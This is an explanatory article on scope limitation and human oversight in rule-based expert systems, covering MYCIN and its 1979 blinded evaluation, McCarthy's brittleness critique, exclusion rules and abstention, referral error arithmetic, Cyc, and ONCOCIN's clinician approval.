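# Human oversight and scope limitation in symbolic AI systems

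## What rule-based systems are and why they were built narrow

Symbolic artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of AI in which programs draw conclusions by applying explicit rules to explicit statements, such as "the patient has a fever". People usually write the rules in advance. The main kind of symbolic program is the rule-based system, whose rules take the form "if these things hold, then conclude that". From the 1970s onward, engineers built such systems to advise on infections, interpret measurements from oil wells, configure computers to customers' orders and help authorise credit-card charges. Those that encoded a specialist's knowledge were called expert systems.

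To keep these systems safe, designers have restricted the cases a system may handle and let a person check and overrule its conclusions. How much either practice achieves depends a good deal on how the system reaches those conclusions.

### Rules, facts and inference

The rules are stored in a rule base, and the facts of the case at hand are stored separately. A program called the inference engine selects the rules that apply to those facts and draws the conclusions. The engine contains no knowledge of the subject, so the same engine can run on rules about infections or cars.

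Here are four invented rules for a car that will not start:

1. If the engine does not turn over and the headlights are dim, then the battery charge is low.
2. If the battery charge is low and the battery is more than five years old, then the battery is worn out.
3. If the battery is worn out, then recommend a new battery.
4. If the engine turns over and the fuel gauge reads empty, then recommend refuelling.

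Suppose a driver reports that the engine does not turn over, the headlights are dim and the battery is six years old. The inference engine can use forward chaining, which starts from these facts and compares the rules with them. Both conditions of rule 1 hold, so the inference engine adds the fact that the charge is low. That fact and the battery's age satisfy rule 2, so it adds that the battery is worn out. Rule 3 then yields the recommendation. Rule 4 never applies, and the run stops when no rule can add anything more.

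Backward chaining starts from the goal, which here is a recommendation. The inference engine finds two rules that end in a recommendation, rules 3 and 4. It tries rule 3 first, which requires a worn-out battery. Rule 2 could establish that, but it requires a low charge, so the program goes back to rule 1. No rule can determine whether the car's engine turns over, so the program asks the driver, and then asks about the headlights. After both answers, it returns to rule 2, asks the battery's age, and works forward to the recommendation. Rule 4 fails on an answer the driver has already given, so the program never asks about the fuel gauge.

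Forward and backward chaining reach the same conclusion. With backward chaining, the system requests only the data relevant to the goal, which matters when a busy person has to type it in.

The program in this example gives bad advice when the real fault is the alternator, the part that recharges the battery while the car runs. The engine does not turn over, the headlights are dim and the battery is six years old, so the program recommends a new battery, which is flat within days. No rule covers alternators, and the program presents this wrong advice exactly as it would present correct advice. Engineers call this brittleness, meaning that a system fails sharply, often without warning, on cases at or beyond the edge of what it covers.

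Developers build a learned system, such as a neural network or a large language model, by collecting examples and running a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit the examples. A network trained on thousands of repair records might well learn the signs of a failed alternator without anyone writing a rule about it. But nobody could open the network, find the five-year limit and change it to four. In the rule base, that change is a one-word edit to rule 2, and a mechanic can read the rule and object to it before any car comes in.

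Rule-based systems can draw on data as well as expert opinion. MYCIN, the Stanford medical program described below, took its rules from specialists' experience, published series of cases, and hundreds of records at three hospitals. People read those records and wrote rules, work that the training procedure does in a learned system.

A readable rule records that one thing is evidence for another, but usually not why. "Streptomycin can cause deafness" is a causal claim, while a local finding that left-handed patients catch a certain infection more often may be chance. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN team's own history, acknowledges that rules of a single kind do not mark this difference.

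### MYCIN, an adviser on antibiotics

MYCIN is the best-documented early rule-based system, largely because *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects a decade of the project's work, including its failures. Bruce Buchanan was a computer scientist at Stanford, and Edward Shortliffe was a medical student there who wrote his dissertation on MYCIN. They worked with Stanley Cohen, the medical school's chief of clinical pharmacology, and Stanton Axline, an infectious-disease physician.

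According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the book's opening chapter, the group first planned to build a monitor rather than a consultant. It would watch physicians' antibiotic orders and warn about unsuitable ones. This was difficult because the program would need expert knowledge of antibiotics before it could criticise a prescription, and it would have to draw data from three separate Stanford computers, in the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology department. A consultant that took its data from a physician at a terminal avoided the need to draw on those computers, at least for the time being.

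MYCIN's medical scope was small. It began with infections of the bloodstream, and the team later added meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. For each patient, the program had to infer the likely organisms, often before the laboratory had identified any, and then choose drugs to cover them. It drew its diagnoses from a fixed list of 120 organisms. Rules linked only 25 of these directly to evidence; for the rest, the program used tables and earlier cultures. The task was still not trivial, because 120 organisms can form on the order of a billion different sets of six.

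The rule base held roughly 600 rules. In simplified form, one rule is that if the culture came from blood, the organism is rod-shaped and does not hold a standard laboratory stain, and the patient has serious burns, then there is weak evidence (0.4) that the organism is pseudomonas. The number is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 for "false" to +1 for "true". When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, the combined factor is *x* + *y* − *xy*. Factors of 0.4 and 0.5 therefore give 0.7, and the total never exceeds 1. The inference engine worked mainly by backward chaining. The team was somewhat surprised that such a simple method was enough for expert-level performance.

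MYCIN only gave advice. A session from June 1978, printed in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, opens with a message that the program exists to "advise you regarding an appropriate choice of infectious disease therapy". Physicians could ask for the reasons behind a recommendation, and they wrote the prescriptions themselves. The message also reads, "It is understood that you have a patient who may have an infection." So the user had to decide whether a case was suitable for the program.

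### The blinded evaluation of 1979

An earlier test on bloodstream infections had given encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and the specialists disagreed among themselves about the right treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) designed the meningitis study in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* to address the first problem and measure the second.

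A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its meningitis rules picked ten difficult past cases from a county hospital. They had to include at least one tuberculous, one fungal and one bacterial case, and one to three viral cases. The researchers ran MYCIN, unchanged, on written summaries of the cases. They gave the same summaries to five Stanford faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, who had no time limit and could use textbooks freely. The treatment the patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case.

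Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format. Nobody told them that one prescriber was a computer program. Each judge marked each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to at least five of eight judges (of 10) | Cases where therapy missed a treatable organism |
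|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best faculty member. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues report (*p* < 0.01) rejects the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good, which is not very surprising because the group included a student who scored 30%. The test does not establish that MYCIN was better than the leading specialists, but the scores do support the claim that it performed at the level of good specialists on these cases. MYCIN also prescribed drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the physicians who had treated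 the patients never missed an organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

In the three cases where MYCIN did not get majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half the judges wanted a different or additional treatment. In one case the judges split four to four. Since faculty specialists averaged only 55.5%, the ratings measure agreement with other experts, as there was no settled right answer to compare against.

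Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small number, but they thought it impractical to ask eight specialists to rate more, and they point to further tests on several hundred cases. Two other limits matter more for the safety of such systems. All ten patients had meningitis, which the rules covered, so the study does not show what the program would have done with a patient whose condition they did not cover. The judges also rated the program's advice by itself, and nobody tested whether a physician would follow MYCIN when it was right and reject it when it was wrong.

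The team had planned from the start to try MYCIN on hospital wards, but it never ran that trial, and it retired the infectious-disease rule base in 1978, a year before the evaluation was published. *Major Lessons from This Work* attributes the decision to what the project had learned about bringing a program into a clinic, and states that performance was not the problem. MYCIN was a standalone program on a large shared computer, and physicians had to type in everything about the patient in answer to its questions. The designers had initially avoided the problem of connecting it to the hospital's own data, but now they faced it again. Some observers also asked who would be responsible for a wrong recommendation.

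### Why designers chose narrow domains

Much AI research in the 1960s looked for general methods of reasoning that would work on any subject. DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, was the first to rely mainly on specialised knowledge instead, and MYCIN's builders followed its example. Specialised knowledge takes a lot of work to encode, because people have to draw it out of experts, write it as rules, run the rules on cases and correct them repeatedly. *Major Lessons from This Work* therefore lists, as one characteristic of a suitable problem, a scope narrow enough for people to build and refine the rule base in a "reasonable" time.

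Another of its criteria is a "closed world", meaning a manageable vocabulary that covers the whole problem. This matters because a program like MYCIN, which weighed evidence for each item on a list its designers had fixed beforehand, cannot reach an answer that is missing from the list. No such list can be complete when the possibilities are endless, as with the intended meanings of ordinary sentences. A narrow problem also tends to have a clear test of success, such as whether the suggested repair fixes the machine. By the end of the 1980s, designers worked on the principle that a system should cover a narrow slice of a field, narrower even than what most human specialists master.

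These reasons mostly concern feasibility. Early designers kept their systems narrow because narrow systems worked and broad ones did not, and any gain in safety was a side effect. Writing rules for a small subject does not in itself prevent a system from being used on cases outside that subject. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, counted MYCIN among programs that focus sharply on a single task, and observed that the knowledge in such programs often does not include a statement of its own limits. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, criticised MYCIN on similar grounds.

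### Two separate safeguards

A system's scope is the set of cases it is meant to handle and the outputs it may give. Scope limitation, as a safeguard, means keeping the system within that scope. Human oversight means that a person can understand, check and change the system's decisions. People often discuss the two together because MYCIN and many of its successors were both narrow and advisory, but either can exist without the other.

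A chain of garages could connect the four car rules to its ordering system. The program would accept only one model of petrol car, and only when the car will not start. Whenever rule 3 applied, the program would order a battery and charge the driver's card without a mechanic seeing the case. Even with this very narrow scope, the driver with the broken alternator would pay for a battery, and nobody would be there to stop the order.

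A second garage lets customers enter any vehicle, including tractors and motorcycles, but a mechanic reviews each recommendation beside the vehicle and can reject it. This garage has human oversight but no scope limitation. The program will recommend a new battery for a tractor just as it would for a car, and whether the owner buys one depends entirely on what the mechanic notices.

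## How the scope of a rule-based system is set and enforced

To stop the second garage's program from advising on tractors, its designers would have to decide which vehicles it covers and write that decision into the program in a form the inference engine can check. A team decides much of a program's scope when it chooses the task, before anyone writes a rule.

### Choosing a task

*Selection of an Appropriate Domain for an Expert System* (Prerau, 1985) sets out the checklist that a team at GTE Laboratories, the research arm of an American telephone company, used to compare possible projects. The team kept revising the checklist as it considered different projects. Many of the items concern management, such as having a senior sponsor and an available expert. The items about scope are stricter. The task should take a human expert between a few minutes and a few hours. It should need several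 hundred important concepts or rules, though Prerau allowed that some systems need thousands. The team should be able to define the inputs and outputs precisely at the start, and it should choose one limited task within a field.

A rule-based system that covers only part of a task should still be useful, and it should be easy to tell whether a given problem falls within that part, which matters for safety. Designers therefore need a boundary that someone can check from facts available before the diagnosis. For example, a garage could limit a diagnostic program by type of vehicle, because staff can easily tell a tractor from a car. Limiting the program to battery faults would be useless at the front desk, because staff can't easily tell whether the battery or the alternator is at fault until the diagnosis is done.

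Bobrow and colleagues gave similar advice from their own projects. They preferred tasks that take an expert an hour or two, and they called a task that depends mostly on common sense a "tar pit". They also steered teams away from tasks that require a program to understand ordinary English or people's intentions. They briefly considered a request for a system to design device controllers, the circuits that connect a computer to its equipment, but declined because every controller had its own requirements. As a rule of thumb, they considered the technology suited to routine work and not to rare, exotic problems. This is sensible engineering, but designers who follow it often leave out the cases in which people most want expert help.

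A system's scope also changes after it goes into use. Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to turn customers' orders into complete, workable computer configurations. Much of XCON's original knowledge concerned one model of computer. Of the 2,500 or so rules engineers later added, about 35% dealt with new types of computer and about 15% extended the task itself, for instance to the floor layout of the equipment. Any check written for the old scope is out of date after each extension.

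### Limiting inputs and outputs

The simplest way to enforce a scope is to accept only certain inputs. MYCIN printed its questions as English sentences, but the physician could reply only with single words or standard phrases, as McCarthy (1984) notes in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. The program therefore did not have to interpret free text, and the restriction also worked as a crude scope check. Doctors came to understand the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and a physician who entered a bacterium missing from the program's vocabulary got the reply "unrecognized response". McCarthy called the program stubborn for this, but the reply, though unhelpful, is much safer than prescribing treatment for a bacterium the program does not cover.

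The garage could do the same with a menu of vehicle types, a permitted range for the battery's age and a required answer to every question. These checks catch typing errors, and they keep out tractors as long as owners answer honestly. A tractor owner who doesn't see "tractor" on the menu may well choose "car" to get to the next screen, so the menu should include "something else", which brings up a message that the program cannot help.

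Designers can also limit a system's outputs, which reduces the harm when an unsuitable case gets past the input checks. If the first garage's program could book a battery test but not order a battery, its reasoning about the broken alternator would still be wrong, but the driver would lose fifteen minutes rather than pay for an unnecessary battery.

### Why rules do not detect unfamiliar cases

A rule tests only the conditions its author wrote. Ordinary forward and backward chaining include no step that compares the case at hand with the cases the author had in mind. For example, if a car-diagnosis program has no term for an alternator, a driver with a broken alternator will give it the same answers as a driver with a worn-out battery. A better inference engine would not help, because the difference is lost before any reasoning starts.

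McCarthy began his criticism of MYCIN with what he called its ontology, the set of things about which the program can hold information. This included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It barely included patients, since MYCIN collected answers to many questions about the current patient but could not compare two patients.

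McCarthy also called a program brittle if it was hard to extend beyond its original scope. His example of failure without warning was MYCIN's advice for a patient with cholera. If the user told MYCIN that the patient had the cholera bacterium in his intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

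In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of his lecture, McCarthy explains that MYCIN's rules lead from facts about the patient to a treatment without predicting what the treatment will do. The physicians who supplied the rules had already considered the effects, so the omission did no harm for the infections they had in mind. The omission matters in cholera, because the damaged intestine loses fluid while the antibiotic is killing the bacteria, and the fluid loss is what kills the patient. McCarthy knew of no formal language that could conveniently express common-sense knowledge about simultaneous events, and he regarded inventing one as a major unsolved problem of AI.

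Restricting the input to a fixed vocabulary detects unfamiliar words, but not an unfamiliar situation that a user can describe in familiar words. MYCIN rejected the new bacterium because its name was not in the vocabulary. It accepted the cholera bacterium, whose name was in the vocabulary, and then gave advice that covered only half of the danger.

McCarthy's example supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. Intestinal infections were outside MYCIN's scope, so a single check on the site of infection would have blocked the advice without anyone having to formalise common sense. McCarthy expected the physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and to look elsewhere for how to treat it. He had asked specialists whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with microcomputers. Some said yes, provided someone kept it up to date. Others said it was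 nowhere near usable because it could not detect its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that the second opinion came partly from programmers' habit of believing that their users are idiots. The specialists in effect disagreed about whether doctors could be trusted to check the scope themselves.

### Preconditions and exclusion rules

Bobrow and colleagues assign part of the work of setting a system's scope to the knowledge engineer, who interviews the experts and writes the rules. The engineer and the expert have to establish the conditions under which the knowledge stops applying. A program can then test those conditions.

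A precondition is a condition that must hold before a rule, or the whole program, may be used. Pride, a Xerox system that helped engineers design the paper path inside photocopiers, attached preconditions to individual design checks. One check, simplified, required a roller to be at least 1.2 times as wide as the roller that drives it, and a separate line stated that the check applied only to rollers wider than 50 mm. A precondition on a garage's whole diagnostic program might require that the vehicle is a petrol car and that the complaint is a failure to start.

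An exclusion rule names a circumstance in which the program must give no answer. The garage could add a rule that if the battery warning light came on while the car was being driven, the program recommends nothing and sends the driver to a mechanic. That light usually indicates a charging fault, so the rule would catch many broken alternators. It would miss some because the bulb had failed or the driver had forgotten seeing the light.

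Exclusion rules stop only the cases that somebody thought of. A rule that MYCIN must abstain when the infection is in the intestines would have excluded the cholera case, but the next physician might have entered a bone infection. A precondition that the infection is in the blood or the membranes around the brain excludes both, along with infections at sites the team never considered. However, it also excludes some cases that the rules would have handled well, and it can't exclude a case because of something the program doesn't ask about. The garage's precondition, for example, would admit a petrol car that had spent the night in a flooded river. It seems best to use preconditions for the outer boundary and exclusion rules for known dangers inside it.

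### Blank answers and the closed-world assumption

If the driver skips the question about the warning light, the program's next step depends on how it treats a statement it can neither prove nor disprove.

Many rule-based systems make the closed-world assumption. If a simple statement in the program's vocabulary, such as "the light came on", does not follow from the program's facts and rules, the program treats it as false. *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of McCarthy's lecture, credits the idea to the computer scientist Raymond Reiter and illustrates it with a database about what can fly. The database states that birds and aeroplanes can fly. Nobody has to enter that camels cannot, because the program concludes this from the absence of a statement that they can.

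In the garage, the blank answer then counts as "the light did not come on", so the exclusion rule does not apply and the program recommends a battery. If the designers had instead written the same knowledge as a precondition that the driver has confirmed the light stayed off, the program could not prove this from a blank and would stop. Where a wrong answer could do serious harm, designers should write the condition so that it needs positive proof, or give every question a third value, "unknown", and write rules for it.

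The closed-world assumption, which treats anything not listed as false, is harmless when the list is complete. If a railway timetable shows no train at three in the morning, there is no train. But if a patient's allergy list is empty, the patient may have no allergies, or nobody may have asked.

A default rule lets a system draw the usual conclusion unless the facts reveal an exception. For example, a bird can fly unless it is a penguin or an ostrich. Logicians call this reasoning nonmonotonic because a new fact can remove earlier conclusions, whereas in ordinary deduction it can only add new ones. In McCarthy's example, you need a lift and know that someone has a car, so you may conclude that he is worth asking. You drop the idea if you learn that the car is being repaired, and take it up again if you hear that it will be ready in half an hour. McCarthy developed a formal version of this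 reasoning called circumscription, which assumes that a property applies to as few things as the stated facts allow. Engineers can then add exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions, without rewriting the existing statements.

Being able to add exceptions easily helps whoever maintains a scope. The danger is that a default supplies a conclusion even when the program has almost no information about the case. If the default is to recommend, every unforeseen case gets a recommendation. A safer default is to refer the case to a person, which gives an unforeseen case at least a chance of reaching someone who can recognise it.

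### An antibiotic adviser that can refuse

*A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around that second default. Its task is close to MYCIN's, choosing an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the organism. The system outputs either a class of antibiotic or an explicit abstention, with no ranked list or confidence score. Identical inputs always produce identical outputs.

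In this design, a layer of clinical rules works out which classes of antibiotic might be appropriate, and a governance layer decides whether the program may issue a recommendation. Because the layers are separate, a hospital can update the clinical rules without changing the checks, and an auditor can inspect either layer alone.

The program first checks that the input is complete and consistent. If a compulsory item is missing or two items conflict, the governance layer can end the case there. Otherwise, the clinical rules run and produce candidate antibiotic classes. Exclusion rules and stewardship constraints, which restrain antibiotic use partly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, then remove candidates or veto the recommendation entirely. A narrow-spectrum class, which acts on relatively few kinds of bacteria, takes priority wherever the clinical rules permit it, and a broader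 class needs an explicit justification. The program treats these constraints as absolute and does not weigh them against the strength of the clinical case.

When the program abstains, it gives one of five reasons. This table uses invented patients for a system that covers adults with suspected kidney infections.

| Reason for abstention | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | A required item is absent | Nobody has recorded whether the patient has a drug allergy |
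| Unknown or unquantified risk | The case involves a risk that the rules cannot assess | The patient has just left a hospital abroad, and no rule covers drug resistance there |
| Conflicting signals | The inputs activate incompatible rules | The record lists a severe penicillin allergy and also a recent course of penicillin with no reaction |
| Explicit exclusion | The case meets a listed criterion for giving no advice | The patient is pregnant, and the designers excluded pregnancy |
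| Conservative ambiguity | Doubt remains although the other conditions permit a recommendation | Two classes pass every check, and no rule prefers either |

The reasons are useful because they call for different responses. A clinician can fill in a missing allergy entry in a minute, but if the case is explicitly excluded, there is no point in consulting the program further.

Gárate and colleagues define the categories as non-overlapping, but a pregnant patient with no allergy record fits two of them, so the order of the checks determines which reason the clinician sees. If the completeness check runs first, the clinician looks up and enters the allergy information, then receives a second refusal because the patient is pregnant. The paper is not quite consistent about the order. Its overview places exclusion rules after the clinical rules, while its section on exclusions states that the program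 does not try to generate a recommendation once an exclusion applies. The program withholds the recommendation in either order, so the clinician loses time but the patient is not endangered.

"Unknown risk" and "conservative ambiguity" are harder to implement than they sound. A program of this kind can abstain for ambiguity only if a rule already defines what counts as ambiguous. If a patient has a dangerous condition that no input field can record, the governance layer has nothing to act on, and the program treats the case as ordinary. Such a layer would not have helped the driver with the alternator unless someone had already added a question relevant to alternators.

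To test such a system, Gárate and colleagues propose a fixed set of synthetic cases. The designers write each case to test one mechanism, such as a particular exclusion rule or the handling of a particular missing field, and record the expected output in advance. A script runs every case and reports the share of outputs that match the expected ones, the share of cases that received a recommendation, and how often each reason for abstention occurred. When the specification requires an abstention, abstaining counts as correct and a recommendation counts as a failure. Because each case tests only one mechanism, a mismatch helps the engineers find the rule at fault.

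Testing with synthetic cases is inexpensive, repeatable and free of patient data, and any team building a rule-based adviser could do it. But it checks only whether the program matches its specification, not whether the specification is medically correct. If the designers wrongly believe that a drug is safe for some group of patients, the rule and the expected answer will probably share the mistake, and the test will pass. In the 1979 evaluation of MYCIN, outside specialists reviewed the program's prescriptions. Gárate and colleagues claim no such review. They used no real patient data, report neither clinical outcomes nor scores from running the synthetic cases, and describe agreement with the specification as "a necessary but not sufficient condition for clinical deployment". Their work specifies how a system should behave but does not yet show that patients would benefit.

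### When referral reduces errors

An abstention does not treat the patient or mend the car. Its value depends on who decides the case next, and how well. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system answers, and if every other case goes to a person, then

total error = coverage × error when answering + (1 − coverage) × human error on referred cases.

Take 1,000 invented cases. The system answers 700 and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 14 errors. People decide the remaining 300 and get 8% wrong, which makes 24. The total is 38 errors, or 3.8%:

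0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.038.

Without the scope checks, the system would answer all 1,000 cases. It would still make 14 errors on the familiar 700, but it would get 25% of the other 300 wrong, adding 75 errors. The total would be 89 errors (8.9%), 51 more than with referral.

The 700 familiar cases contribute the same 14 errors either way, so the comparison depends on the other 300. Referral reduces errors if people get fewer than 25% of those cases wrong, and increases them above that rate. People's error rate has to be measured on the same 300 cases. Their rate on everyday cases would probably be an underestimate, because the cases a system refuses tend to be harder.

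Designers can also refer too many cases to people. Suppose a cautious team tightens the rules and refers another 200 of the 700 familiar cases. These cases are easy, and the system errs on 1% of them, while people, who get tired and mistype things, err on 4%. People therefore make 8 errors where the system would have made 2, and the total rises from 38 to 44. Instead of relying on a general preference for caution, it is more useful to check whether people do better than the system on each group of cases.

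The formula also guards against a misleading statistic. A developer can often lower a system's error rate on the cases it answers by having it refuse any that look difficult, but people must then handle those cases and may get them wrong. The error rate therefore has to be reported with coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and the human error rate on referred cases.

Scope checks also miss some cases. Suppose 30 of the 300 unfamiliar cases get past the checks and the system errs on a quarter of them, as before. It now answers 730 cases with 21.5 errors on average, and people make 21.6 errors on the other 270, for a total error rate of about 4.3%. That is still far better than having no checks, but the error rate on the cases the system answers has risen from 2% to 2.9%, and the program's output would not show which answers to distrust.

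The formula gives every error the same weight and leaves out the time people spend on referred cases. If each referred case takes ten minutes, the 300 cases take 50 hours and prevent 51 errors, or about an hour of work per error. Most hospitals would consider an hour worthwhile to prevent a wrong antibiotic for a dangerous infection, but the garage might not consider it worthwhile to prevent an unnecessary battery test.

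### The case against narrow scope

Narrowing a system's scope can reduce its coverage. Gárate and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that machine learning may suit a task better when coverage is the priority and developers have large amounts of outcome data. But a system with a narrow task can still have high coverage. By 1986, XCON was configuring more than 97% of the orders that Digital received for its VAX-11 computers. Digital made the computers and kept a database of their parts, which gave it unusual control over what an order could contain. Hospitals don't have this kind of control over their patients' conditions.

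A narrow scope also leaves the difficult work to people. Bobrow and colleagues present this as a benefit at Digital, where staff who had configured orders by hand became more productive and more satisfied once the program took over the repetitive ones. But a junior doctor at night who enters a patient's details and gets an abstention has lost several minutes and is no better informed. A large volume of referred cases could also make people less accurate. In the worked example, if their error rate rose from 8% to 15%, the total error rate would rise from 3.8% to 5.9%, and about two-fifths of the benefit of referral would be lost.

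Someone also has to supply the general knowledge that the program lacks. After McCarthy's lecture, an audience member suggested that a patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense. McCarthy replied in *Common Sense Reasoning* that with MYCIN the physician is supposed to supply common sense, and that it was not clear whether the program needed it too, but he thought many other kinds of program would be useless without it.

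Human specialists are also narrow, but they know enough outside their field to recognise when a problem needs someone else. A heart specialist can recognise a stroke, for example, and medicine has an established practice of referring patients when a problem reaches the limits of one doctor's knowledge. A narrow rule base lacks the wider knowledge needed to recognise when to refer a case.

The AI researcher Douglas Lenat concluded that designers should build broader knowledge into their systems. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) start from McCarthy's description of brittleness and ask how people cope with the unexpected. They argue that when specialised knowledge fails, people fall back on more general knowledge, though reluctantly, because it is less powerful. People also draw analogies with seemingly unrelated subjects. A doctor who is stuck may think of the disease as an enemy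 in a war, which suggests the idea of containing it. A program with a few hundred rules about one subject cannot fall back on general knowledge or draw such analogies.

Engineers extending a rule base often find it quicker to copy and edit a similar entry than to write a new one, and a larger rule base is more likely to contain a close match. On this view, a large rule base should become easier to extend as it grows, while a small one remains brittle and each new rule takes more effort to add.

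In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) turned the argument into a general claim. Feigenbaum had been one of the leaders of the DENDRAL project. They kept the principle that a program needs to know a great deal about the world in which it operates, and added the Breadth Hypothesis. To behave intelligently in unexpected situations, they proposed, a program must be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. If they were right, only breadth can cure brittleness, because scope checks make a program decline the cases it cannot handle without making it any more able to handle them.

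The hypothesis explains the cholera case well. A program containing the fact that people die when they lose too much fluid would have had some chance of detecting the problem with two weeks of tetracycline. The hypothesis is less convincing as an argument against limiting scope, because checking the site of infection takes almost no effort and is often enough for safety, even if the patient still needs a doctor. Broad rule bases also have limits, and a program that always has a vaguer rule to fall back on may give less indication that it has reached them than one that runs out of rules. Analogies need checking as well, since comparing medicine to war can suggest foolish treatments as easily as sensible ones.

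Lenat had already begun to test the idea. His earlier programs had searched for new concepts by applying rules of thumb, and they tended to make promising discoveries and then stop making progress, which convinced him that they needed much more common sense. The Cyc project began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, with a plan to spend a decade building a very large base of everyday facts and rules. Lenat and colleagues wrote that Cyc's performance, once it had accumulated enough specific knowledge, would test whether problems could be solved by distant analogy.

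Work on Cyc went on for about forty years, mostly at the company Cycorp, and Lenat led it until his death in 2023. The rule base grew to tens of millions of statements, and Cycorp sold applications built on it to businesses and government agencies. Cyc was an extraordinary store of hand-written everyday knowledge, but it did not become the flexible general intelligence that Lenat was trying to build. Customers paid to use it for particular tasks, much as they had with the expert systems it was meant to surpass.

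This does not refute the Breadth Hypothesis, because its defenders can reply that Cyc never reached the threshold at which breadth begins to help. That reply is hard to answer, since nobody knew where the threshold was. But it is of little use to someone designing a rule-based system now, who has to decide what the program will do with a case its rules do not cover. Even after four decades of work on breadth, that designer still needs to write a check that detects such cases and find a person to handle them.

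## What the human overseer can do

Some human overseers take the cases a program refuses, while others type in the facts, ask for advice, approve each result or rewrite the rules. These roles, listed roughly in order of increasing power, differ in what the person sees and what they can change.

| Role | What the person sees | What they can change | Errors they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data | The program's questions | The facts of one case | Wrong or missing facts |
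| Asking for advice | A recommendation, sometimes with reasons | Their own decision | Bad advice that they recognise as bad |
| Receiving a critique | Comments on a plan they wrote | Their own plan | Their own slips |
| Approving each output | A proposed decision, before it takes effect | That decision | Wrong outputs, if they know something the program does not |
| Deciding referred cases | Cases the program refused, with the reason | The whole decision in those cases | Errors the program would have made by answering |
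| Hearing appeals | The record of a past decision and any new evidence | That decision, after the fact | Wrong decisions that somebody contests |
| Editing the rules | The rule base and its results | Every later decision | Errors that would otherwise recur |

The driver with the broken alternator cannot expose the fault by entering data. A mechanic who approves each recommendation beside the car can test the alternator and cancel the battery replacement. A mechanic who handles only the cases the program refuses and refers never sees this driver, because the program did not refuse the case. An appeal might get the driver a refund after a second breakdown. A person who edits the rules can add a question about the warning light, which protects later drivers as well.

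### Entering data and asking for advice

A person's influence through data entry depends on whether the person or the program controls the conversation. MYCIN chose the questions, so a physician who knew the crucial fact had to wait for the program to ask about it. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of the MYCIN team's history, traces this to the team's wish to avoid interpreting free text. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher, built BAOBAB, an addition that let physicians volunteer facts, but it never worked well enough to go into MYCIN.

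Users of an advisory system can ignore its advice, which limits the harm bad advice can do. They can also choose not to consult it. The MYCIN team suspected that most physicians would not use the system, because they seemed satisfied with their own way of choosing antibiotics and a consultation could take half an hour or more when the shared computer was busy. A system that gives advice only when asked can't correct the mistakes of a doctor who feels too sure to ask.

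### Approving a plan, or having one criticised

The Stanford group's next medical system, ONCOCIN, gave the doctor a treatment plan to approve. Cancer centres treat many patients under protocols, experimental treatment plans that set out drugs, doses and tests. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues explain in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* that a protocol often ran to 40 to 60 pages and that a major centre might use 30 to 60 of them. Busy doctors relied on memory, so some patients got too much or too little of a drug. ONCOCIN stored the protocols as rules, and Stanford's oncology clinic began limited use of it in May 1981.

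After examining a patient, the doctor filled in an on-screen copy of the clinic's usual paper form. Apart from two blood counts and any recent radiation therapy, the doctor chose what to enter and in what order. Meanwhile, the program worked out a treatment plan, which it then displayed. The doctor could read an explanation of each recommendation before approving or changing the plan, and the program recorded any changes for later review. This took five to seven minutes and replaced paperwork that the doctor would have done anyway.

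If a patient restarts treatment after an aborted cycle and their blood counts do not call for a lower dose, one of ONCOCIN's rules still sets the drugs in two standard combinations at 75% of the previous dose. The rule does not account for why the cycle ended. If a snowstorm closed the clinic and the patient had tolerated the drugs well, the doctor would know this and might reasonably restore the full dose. Having the doctor approve the plan works well against this kind of error, where the doctor has a relevant fact that the program lacks. It works less well if the doctor has mistyped a platelet count, because the resulting plan may look sensible.

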